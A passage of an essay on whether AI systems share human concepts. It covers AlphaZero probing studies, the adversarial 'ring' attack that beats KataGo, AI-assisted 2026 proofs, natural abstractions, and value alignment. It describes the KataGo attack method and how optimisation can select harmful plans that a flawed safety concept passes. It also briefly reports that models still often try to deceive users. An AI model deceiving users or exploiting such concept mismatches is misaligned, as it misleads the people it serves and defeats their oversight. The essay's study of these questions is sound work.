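4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty for large parameters. This brings v closer to the actual result and p closer to what the search found.

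If the network forecasts 0.8 and then loses, the first term is (−1 − 0.8)², or 3.24. If it had forecast −0.5, the term would be 0.25. No part of the formula rewards the network for playing like a person.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. During training it discovered much of what human players know, including which groups can survive, when a player can safely ignore a threat, and several *joseki*, standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries. At one stage the *joseki* it played most often was one that professionals commonly use, but later it more often played a variation that was new to them.

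AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders only late in training, whereas human beginners learn about them early. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Silver and colleagues therefore suggested that AlphaGo Zero's strategy might be "qualitatively different to human play".

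People could still follow much of what was different about the programs' play. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, a commentary on the Go site 361points, describes the early invasion of a corner that holds a single enemy stone as the biggest blind spot in human Go. Professionals took up this invasion after seeing the programs play it.

The commentary also describes a position that AlphaGo Zero played differently from AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had started from human games. Master usually made a solid connection, while Zero tended to choose a move that left Black stronger on the outside and weaker in the corner. Zero surpassed Master after 40 days of training (DeepMind, 2017), but both were far better than any human, so very strong players can choose different moves in a common position. The difference may not be very deep, since human players can describe it in terms they already use.

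### Human concepts in a chess network

Moves are indirect evidence of concepts, so researchers have also looked inside the network of AlphaZero, which applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and other games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and colleagues used a tool called a probe to search the network for human chess concepts.

To look for material advantage, for example, they first calculate each side's pieces in a large set of positions. They then feed the positions to the network, record its internal numbers (z₁, z₂ and so on) and look for weights that turn those numbers into the right answer:

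prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which were (2, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 1) in positions where White's advantage was 3, −1 and 5 pawns. The formula 2z₁ − z₂ gives all three advantages. If it also works on positions that weren't used to choose its weights, the network contains the information in an easily readable form. Repeating this for each layer and each stage of training shows where and when the information appears.

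Many human chess concepts could be read from AlphaZero in this way, from simple ones, such as whether a king is in check, to king safety and piece mobility. Many became readable during a fairly short period early in training, when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing fast. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games from different stages of its million training steps. He judged that it learned the value of the pieces between steps 16,000 and 32,000, and that it had improved at assessing king safety by step 64,000 and at telling which attacks would succeed by step 128,000.

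This is better evidence of convergence than a match between two language models, because AlphaZero was trained without human games. But a probe can find a concept that a network doesn't use. If a network represented a pendulum only by the sum and the difference of its angle and speed, a probe would still find the angle. The positions also came from human games, so the probes show how well the concepts fit AlphaZero's network in the kinds of position that people reach.

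Separately trained versions of AlphaZero did not always make the same choices. McGrath and colleagues compared four of them on the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening that people have studied for centuries. Human masters play both the Berlin Defence and an older reply for Black, the move of a rook's pawn. Two of the versions strongly preferred the Berlin Defence, and the other two strongly preferred the pawn move.

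### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that people already have. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for others in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which a journal published in 2025:

1. They collected positions in which a late version of AlphaZero chose a different move from a somewhat weaker one, since these probably required knowledge it had gained late in training.
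2. For each position, they compared the network's internal numbers along the line it preferred (z⁺) with those along worse lines (z⁻). They looked for a list of weights v that always gave the better line the higher total, so that v·z⁺ > v·z⁻, using as few non-zero weights as possible. Each such list was a candidate concept.
3. They tested whether another player could learn it. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some positions that illustrated the candidate, then checked whether it chose better moves in others. Most candidates failed.
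4. They kept a candidate only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games could.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each tried to solve some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four scored higher in the last round than in the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

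Each round had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra correct answer. If each player had been equally likely to improve or decline by chance, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the test. It is reasonable evidence that top players can learn from AlphaZero's unusual ideas, but it shows only roughly how much.

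It also can't show whether AlphaZero has concepts that people can't learn. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a simple weighted sum, and the third step discards those that are hard to pass on. Schut and colleagues acknowledged they had found only a subset of the possible concepts.

The researchers suggested that AlphaZero and the grandmasters differed partly because they had different aims. AlphaZero learns to judge a position assuming both sides will play perfectly. A human player has limited time and an opponent who makes mistakes, so a slightly weaker move that is hard to answer can be the better choice. Two players who follow the same rules can therefore have reason to group positions differently.

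### A ring of stones

Strong Go programs also lack some knowledge that ordinary players have. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs that had also learned mainly by playing themselves. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though not by playing Go well.

An attacker can beat the Go program KataGo by letting it build a ring of stones around a small living group, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. A group dies when it runs out of empty neighbouring points, whatever its shape, and an amateur who counts these points can see the danger. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers behind the attack, learned to use it himself and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's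 help.

One conjecture is that the network judges a group by passing information from stone to stone, and counts the same points more than once when the group forms a ring. The attack also worked against other Go programs without changes. In 2024 some of the same researchers tried to repair the weakness by training on such positions and by using a different type of network, but newly trained attackers still won.

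KataGo evidently has something close to the human concept of a safe group, since it could hardly beat professionals without one. Its concept matches the human one in nearly all the positions that arise between strong players, which are the positions it learned from, but differs in positions that good players rarely create. The convergent abstraction hypothesis would predict this pattern, which shows that many shared answers are not enough to infer a shared concept. Several programs made the same mistake, so their agreement did not guarantee that they were right.

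### How far the rules fix the concepts

Some of what AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero shared with human players follows from the rules alone. In Go, a group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe. The opponent can't fill either eye without first filling the other, because a stone placed in an eye would have no empty point beside it and would capture nothing. A player who didn't act on this fact would lose.

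The values of chess pieces are a less obvious example. People usually count a knight or bishop as worth 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet and colleagues estimated the values from AlphaZero's own games. The table compares both sets of values with the number of squares each piece attacks on an empty board, averaged over its 64 possible positions.

| Piece | Squares attacked | Human value | Value from AlphaZero's games |
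|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 5.25 | 3 | 3.05 |
| Bishop | 8.75 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Rook | 14 | 5 | 5.63 |
| Queen | 22.75 | 9 | 9.5 |

The rules set how the pieces move, which determines the order of their values but not the exact values. A bishop attacks many more squares than a knight but is worth only slightly more, because it can reach only half the board and other pieces block it, while the knight jumps over them. Tomašev and colleagues also had AlphaZero play chess with altered rules. When pawns could advance two squares from anywhere, the other pieces were worth less relative to a pawn. This supports the view that the values come from the game and not from human habits.

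The rules of a game determine which concepts a player needs to win, but players can differ more where several plans work about equally well. For example, the rules don't seem to determine whether to play the Berlin Defence in chess, or whether to favour the corner or the outside in a Go opening.

Games are an unusually favourable case for convergence. A game's rules describe it completely, and AlphaGo Zero started with the exact rules, the layout of the board and a clear definition of winning. Scientists, by contrast, have to work out nature's rules and decide what they want to explain. Chess and Go have also lasted because people find their patterns interesting, so they may suit human concepts better than a randomly chosen game would.

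### Points that are one unit apart

Mathematics also has exact rules, but they don't determine which ideas a proof uses. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about points on a flat surface. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points, can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs. A finer grid, with a spacing of 1/5, does better:

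- Points five steps apart along a row or column are one unit apart, which gives 100 pairs.
- So are points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². There are four such slants with 42 pairs each, or 168 in all.

The total is 268. For more points, Erdős chose spacings that could be made up in many such ways, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he thought that for any exponent greater than 1, the number of pairs would be below n to that power once n was large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed exponent greater than 1, the number of pairs can reach n to that power for infinitely many values of n.

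Mullainathan could still be right that the proof made conceptual progress even though it combined existing ideas, since the first people to combine two known ideas often get credit for a new one. But the question, the notion of distance and the mathematics the model had learned all came from people, and the disagreement with Erdős was about what is true rather than how to describe it.

### A theory physicists already used

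Physicists use Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954, to describe every fundamental force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026), a physics blog post, explains that physicists could make predictions from the quantum version using well-tested approximations and simulations. But nobody had proved that a mathematically consistent theory lay behind the approximations. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced such a proof.

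OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory runs to 1,147 pages. Lausson (2026), in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, reported that the five experts OpenAI had given it to would not publish it until they were sure it was right. They accepted it a month later. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explained that a computer could determine whether the formal proof was valid, but that it was harder to establish whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced.

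The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, someone who wants to prove that an equation has an interesting solution might prove only that it has a solution, which could be zero. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

Douglas and colleagues also found that the earlier work behind the construction was "not properly credited". Mathematical physicists had already found suitable axioms and shown that simpler theories satisfied them, and some had made progress towards harder ones. A reader who doesn't know which steps came from them may mistake the proof for an AI system's independent discovery, when it partly extends human work. The missing credit therefore makes P(M | S) look lower than it is.

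The main concept was certainly human, since physicists had been using Yang–Mills theory for decades. The proof added certainty that the concept is sound. It may also contain new technical ideas, but the committee's November statement covered correctness and credit, not the originality of the methods.

Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were also using AI to work on the same problem. They posted their unfinished work after OpenAI had its result, according to 4gravitons. Alpöge had also worked on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, by the time OpenAI announced its own in September. These near-cases of multiple discovery are easy to explain because both problems are on a famous list with a million-dollar prize for each, and both teams were using language models with similar training.

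### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A known formula closely estimates how many primes there are below a number x, and its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros are complex numbers. If θ is the upper limit of their real parts, leaving aside the trivial zeros, the error is at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors.

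The hypothesis is equivalent to θ being ½, the lowest possible value. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, and the hypothesis limits the error in estimating that number to about 10⁵⁰. If θ were 0.9, the limit would be about 10⁹⁰. The weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is that θ is less than 1.

OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker statement on 6 October, and number theorists have since worked through it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This is the clearest of the 2026 cases because the people judging the ideas understand them and know where many of them came from.

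It also suggests that human mathematicians already had most of the necessary concepts but had not combined them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that OpenAI's October papers contained "clever new ideas" and that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with these ideas once they understood them. This is compatible with Dunn's remark, because a new way to connect two old concepts is itself an idea that people can reuse.

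The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is much harder to judge. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, announced it on 20 November. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and several independent checkers have confirmed it. The possible gap that Douglas and colleagues found for Yang–Mills is a smaller worry here, because the Riemann hypothesis is a short and precise statement.

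The proof had no version written for people to read. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one had passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Four days after the announcement, Williams wrote that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contained new ideas.

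The proof may be long because Claude used concepts that people lack, or because it used familiar ones in an extremely roundabout way. Lean also requires details that a mathematician would skip, and much of the code may be routine. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) had warned that a machine's proof can pass every test and still lack the insight that people gain while working one out. So the fact that nobody understood the proof in November is not evidence that it contains alien concepts.

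Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. The weaker result needed only connections, which makes it somewhat more likely that a connection will also be enough for the full result, but the two proofs may have little in common.

Mathematicians may soon be able to compare Claude's proof with one written without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, and Williams reported in late November that mathematicians were still checking it. The shared conclusion would mean little, since Riemann had stated the hypothesis and most mathematicians already believed it. A comparison of the intermediate ideas in the two proofs would be much more informative. If those ideas matched, that would still be only moderate evidence that the problem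 requires them, because Claude and Masullo both learned from the same number theory. If the proofs were very different, the problem would clearly not require one particular set of ideas.

### The three questions

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero shared the rules, the board layout and the aim of winning with human players, but they did not learn from human games, books or teachers. P(M | S) is therefore lower for them than for the vintage language models, at least for concepts that are not obvious from the rules. It is high for the 2026 proofs because people chose the problems and the models had learned human definitions and techniques.

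In games, AI systems and people largely agree on basic concepts, such as the value of a queen in chess or which groups are alive in Go, but agree less on openings and long-term plans. Some of AlphaZero's concepts were missing from human games, though four grandmasters seem to have learned a few of them. KataGo's concept of a safe group matched the human one almost everywhere except in ring-shaped groups. In mathematics, experts recognised the ideas in the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the proof for Yang–Mills theory builds on human work. Nobody yet knows whether the Riemann hypothesis itself will also show such overlap with human ideas.

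Separately trained versions of AlphaZero settled on different opening moves and all played superbly, so there were workable alternatives in openings. KataGo's way of judging groups gives wrong answers that an opponent can exploit, so it is not an equal alternative to the human one. Different proofs of one theorem can show that more than one set of ideas is enough to prove it, but they can't be rivals in Trizio's sense because they can't conflict.

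## Arguments about the concepts of superhuman AI

Someone who asks an AI system to protect forests needs it to share their concept of a forest. If the system counted plastic trees as trees, it could follow the instruction exactly and still produce the wrong result. People can correct such mistakes in a system whose work they understand, but a superhuman system might act on a mismatch nobody had noticed.

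According to *Convergence of abstractions*, if a system that models the world already represents human values accurately, engineers could build a simpler system around it that takes this representation as its goal. The page describes this as far from a sufficient plan for safety.

One difficulty is that a system can have a concept without caring about it. Readers of *The Plan*, a 2025 update by the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, disagreed about whether anyone could turn a chosen concept into a mind's goal. One thought it hopeless, because values are spread across a mind's habits, principles and ways of thinking. Another pointed out that people can make good plans for goals they don't have, which suggests that someone could redirect a system's ability to plan.

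### Wentworth's hypothesis

Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It has three parts, and he proposed a kind of experiment for each:

1. The world can be summarised. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. To test this, researchers would simulate a system in detail and measure how much information reaches distant places.
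2. Humans use those summaries. They are the concepts of everyday thought and language. Researchers would check whether people recognise the summaries that come out of the simulation.
3. Other minds will use them too. Researchers would train many kinds of system in an environment whose summaries they already know, then look for those summaries inside each system.

A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but only the angle to which it has turned affects the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, a sled's speed could depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon, but controlling perhaps a dozen of them is enough to get the same speed every time.

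Some of the three parts can hold without the others. People managed without the concept of entropy for most of history, so there may be other good summaries that nobody uses yet.

### What distant molecules reveal

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a sealed box. Its molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. If the uncertainty grows tenfold each time, an observer who knew the velocities to 20 decimal places could no longer predict them after 20 collisions, which take a few billionths of a second in ordinary air. Collisions can't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box, so only these remain useful for prediction. If the number and the size are known, knowing the energy is equivalent to knowing the temperature. *The Plan* argues that this would be true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

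A simplified case shows how temperature connects distant parts of the gas. Suppose the gas is equally likely to be hot or cold, and a molecule is fast 60% of the time in hot gas and 40% in cold gas. An observer looks at the left end of the box and predicts whether a particular molecule at the right end is fast.

| What the observer knows | Chance that the molecule on the right is fast |
|---|---|
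| Nothing | 50% |
| One molecule on the left is fast | 52% |
| About 600 of 1,000 molecules on the left are fast | 60% |
| The same, plus the exact speed of each of the 1,000 | 60% |
| Only that the gas is hot | 60% |

The thousand molecules are useful only because they indicate the temperature, so once the observer knows the temperature, further details about the left end add nothing. In a real gas such as helium, a cubic millimetre at room temperature contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ atoms, and their speeds would give the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree.

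The gas is a favourable example because it has settled into a steady state, which a forest never does. Even so, physicists have to choose how finely to divide a gas's possible states before they can calculate its entropy, so not every concept in the theory of heat is determined by the molecules alone. Temperature is less affected, since the energy of the gas doesn't depend on that choice.

### Natural latents

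Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, generalised the example into a theorem. A latent is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, as temperature explains the speeds of molecules. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, one part of the system tells you nothing more about another.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from any one part alone.

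The theorem assumes that two reasoners, Alice and Bob, divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. It also assumes that each has a latent that meets the mediation condition, though the two latents may be completely different. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent can be calculated from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

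The "if" half holds because everything that X₁ and X₂ reveal about each other has to pass through Bob's latent, B. Alice's latent, A, can be worked out from either part, so it is among the things they reveal about each other. Wentworth and Lorell proved this with diagrams, and *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof. In the language of information theory, the exact case takes one line:

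H(A | B) = I(A; A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) = 0

H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. I(X₁; X₂ | B) is how much that person would learn about one part from seeing the other, and it is zero under mediation.

For the "only if" half, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent, which the rules allow. Alice's latent can be calculated from his only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must satisfy the redundancy condition, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

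The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, unless the bias is very slight. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

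This result shows when translation is possible, but it is weaker than the hypothesis. Bob could predict the right end of the box from a list of every molecule's speed at the left end. He could calculate the temperature from that list, but he might never do so. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will often use natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that is enough to make the prediction. They offer this as an intuition, without a proof.

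Natural latents also don't always exist, and where they do, the theorem determines what information they contain but not the form it takes. *The Plan* lists choosing the form as an unsolved problem, along with finding the laws that connect one summary to another. Form can matter a good deal in practice. The navigator Hipour, for example, could not follow a drawing of directions he already knew.

Alice and Bob need to make the same predictions only about the two parts in question, so the argument can still apply to superhuman AI, which should predict better than people do overall. An AI system could know far more than we do about everything else and still have to share our concept of temperature.

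### Shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, accepts that different learners often arrive at the same concepts but compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to swim fast through water. Their shape also depends on having a spine, so squid, which have none, look quite different. The post argues that learners likewise form similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments, but may not if their design or goals change.

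Some of the pressures are very general. An apple has roughly 10²⁵ independent physical details, but its position and momentum are often enough to predict what it will do, so any learner with limited memory gains by treating it as one object. Other concepts require learners to have more in common:

| What aliens would share with us | Concepts the post expects them to share |
|---|---|
| The laws of physics | Arithmetic, geometry, objects, causes |
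| Also a similar size and surroundings | Liquids, containers, paths, tools, markets |
| Also human data, or a study of the Earth | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

Current AI systems are in the last row. They learn from photographs of scenes that somebody thought worth photographing, taken with cameras that record the light human eyes can see, and from text about what interests people. Some critics conclude that AI agrees with us because it learns from human artefacts at human scale. Adding satellite images and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them and chose where to point them. On this account, agreement among current models is not evidence that a system trained on other data would agree.

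A commenter on the post who defended natural abstractions replied that only two pressures are needed, to predict well and to use time and space efficiently, and that nearly all learners are under both. The commenter expected agents with different senses to share many concepts but granted that they would also have some of their own. Another reply, in a later copy of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, was that the evolution of wings and the physics of flight are parts of the same phenomenon, since wings would not keep evolving if the physics did not make them advantageous.

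Defenders can also explain many cultural differences by differences in data. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would soon form one if they moved somewhere snowy.

Another objection is that similarity depends on how you measure it. Colours that are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue can be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If no description is the natural one, there may be no natural groups. The reply was that a concept need not be a visible cluster. If points come from two sources, stretching and bending the picture may hide the clusters, but the probabilities still show that there were two sources. This answers the objection for concepts defined by probability, such as natural latents, but it doesn't show that real learners will find them.

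The two hypotheses therefore agree about any concept that good prediction and limited resources are enough to produce, but differ over how many human concepts are of this kind. *Abstractions are not Natural* criticises the natural version, and critics often object that many systems don't seem to share abstractions. This version risks becoming untestable if its defenders can dismiss each such system as too weak or too narrow to count. It would then be as hard to refute as Merton's claim that every singleton is really a multiple. To test it fairly, researchers would need to choose the systems in advance and vary their senses, goals and design while keeping the world the same. Concepts that appeared in all of the systems would support Wentworth's natural version, and concepts that disappeared when the design changed would support the convergent version.

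### Whether new concepts replace old ones

If a more capable system keeps our concepts and adds its own, people can still use the shared ones to give it instructions. If it replaces ours, its concepts will match ours less closely as it improves. The history of physics has examples of both. Engineers still use Newton's gravitational force, although general relativity explains gravity without a force, but hardly anyone still calculates with caloric, the fluid once thought to carry heat.

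The evidence from AI is also mixed. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people and 11 language models listed for the same moral cases. The models listed most of what people mentioned. Even in the 100 cases where models seemed to have missed the most of what people mentioned, there were 5,748 considerations that only a model listed and 2,542 that only people listed, or about five and two per model in each case. The models added many points about practical wisdom and the limits of one's own perspective, while people more often raised consequences specific to the case.

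This looks more like adding than replacing, but it involves considerations rather than concepts, and these models had learned from human writing. An older study of 84 image networks by Thomas Fel and colleagues, cited in a later update to AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* (2021), points the other way. The more accurately those networks recognised objects, the less their visual strategies resembled people's.

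Researchers could determine whether AI models keep using a particular human concept, such as temperature, by following one family of models as it improves. At each stage, they would disable the part of the model that represents the concept. If this kept making the model's predictions worse, the concept would still be in use. If later models predicted better and disabling that part no longer affected their predictions, something else would have replaced the concept.

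### Whether people could learn them

New concepts would be less of a problem if people could learn them. Four chess grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, but the researchers had already discarded candidate concepts that were hard to teach to another network.

A comment on *The Plan* gives an example of something that might be beyond human understanding. Methanol freezes at −98 °C, and nobody can explain intuitively why it isn't −96. A computer simulation of the molecules gives the right answer, and people can understand the program, but there are too many interactions for anyone to follow how they add up to that number. Another reader thought rougher rules might at least explain why it isn't −108. A superhuman system might be able to keep track of all the interactions at once and have concepts for patterns among them.

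People may understand how a superhuman AI system works without being able to think as it does. To test whether they can learn to, researchers could teach the system's new concepts to one group of people, give another group the same amount of ordinary practice, and then test both on unfamiliar problems. The concepts should include some that had seemed hard to teach. If the first group did better, that would suggest superhuman concepts are mostly things people haven't thought of yet. If people repeatedly failed to learn the concepts but small AI systems learned them easily, the obstacle would more likely be human minds. If neither could learn them, the concepts might need more capacity than either has.

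### Whether a few mismatches are enough

Many plans depend on several concepts at once, which raises the chance that at least one AI concept will differ from the human one. If a plan relies on 100 concepts and each independently has a 99% chance of matching ours, the chance that all of them match is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most of the mismatches might be harmless. For example, a system that groups bats with birds could still look after both. But a slight error about what counts as consent could do serious damage.

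Searching for the best plan makes mismatches more dangerous. Suppose a system considers a million plans and wrongly classes 1,000 harmful ones as safe. A plan chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. But suppose the safe plans score at most 10 for achieving the system's goal, while some of the misclassified ones score 12 because they save effort by ignoring a real danger. A system that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose a harmful one every time, even though its concept of safety is right in 99.9% of cases. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes this point with photographs altered to fool image networks, which rarely make such errors unless someone searches for images that cause them.

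A more hopeful view appears in *Dialogue*, a 2026 written debate between davidad and Gabriel Alfour, who are both concerned with AI risk. davidad compared a model that has understood goodness to a student who has understood differentiation. The student still makes mistakes in exams, but they are different mistakes, and practice tends to correct them. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad thinks some models are already close enough to good values that their further reflection will more likely than not benefit humanity. If so, small mismatches with good values should shrink as a system thinks for longer.

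Both views make predictions that researchers could check. They could have a system choose the best of 10 plans, then of 1,000, then of 100,000, and ask people to judge each choice. If the share of harmful choices grew with the number of plans, that would mean small mismatches matter a great deal. If the share stayed flat or fell, especially when the system had more time to reflect, that would support davidad's view. The test works only for plans that people can judge, so it gives less reassurance about systems far more capable than people.

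### Whether "good" is like "temperature"

Temperature meets the redundancy condition because measuring any large enough part of a gas gives the same result. If "good" were natural in the same sense, separate societies, and perhaps separate kinds of mind, should agree about it. Human societies agree about some moral questions and disagree about many others, so at most part of the concept seems to meet the condition.

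Readers of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raised an evolutionary objection. Human moral instincts probably evolved because our ancestors lived in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals who had to cooperate. Intelligent creatures that lived like ants might have no similar idea of good. Another reader replied that instincts and concepts are separate. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly selfless, yet they have concepts of both, so an AI system could understand human goodness without sharing our instincts.

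The defender of natural abstractions who thought two pressures were enough also guessed that "good" is not natural in general, though it might be for anyone trying to predict humans. This seems the most plausible position, and it would make "good" partly a concept about people, which an AI system could learn from us much as it learns about money. But for a system that learns from human ratings, "what people approve of" might be more useful for prediction than "what is good", and the two differ whenever people are fooled.

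Language models learn a good deal about human morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models internally separate moral concepts much as people do when labelling text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) looked for six concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and found that models represented them as related but distinct. A psychological theory divides these concerns into ones that protect individuals and ones that hold groups together. The study found no sign of that division, and the way models related the concerns reflected the statistics of the training text instead. But the test was very weak, because there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a one in ten chance of occurring by luck.

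Some models also confuse kinds of good that people keep apart. Cho and Leshinskaya (2026) suspected this might happen because the same word describes a good deed, a good meal and a good sentence. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya found that a sentence's morality had too much influence on how some models represented the sentence's grammar, compared with human judgements. Removing the activity associated with morality corrected the problem, so the models had the information to tell the two apart.

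In *Dialogue*, davidad claimed that leading models had grasped a natural concept of good between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Alfour thought that neither people nor models had found one, and that human morality fails outside familiar situations. In one test case, abortion, davidad gave almost no moral weight to the first few weeks of pregnancy and a great deal to the period after a fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour objected that many people see moral weight in the early weeks, and that most babies couldn't survive without their parents either.

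The disagreement doesn't refute davidad, who said that most people haven't grasped the concept. But davidad's renewed confidence came largely from conversations with language models. Alfour replied that models give contradictory answers depending on the prompt and who is asking, which is a good reason to give the conversations little weight. davidad also conceded that models still often try to deceive their users.

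Better evidence would come from learners that had never read human moral writing. Researchers could train agents in simulated societies, some made up of unrelated individuals who need each other's help and others organised like ant colonies, and then see how the agents sort new situations. If agents from every kind of society separated good from bad roughly as people do, "good" would look more like "temperature", a concept that different minds could reach independently. If only the agents from human-like societies did, the concept would depend on a particular kind of social life, and an AI system would have to learn it from us.
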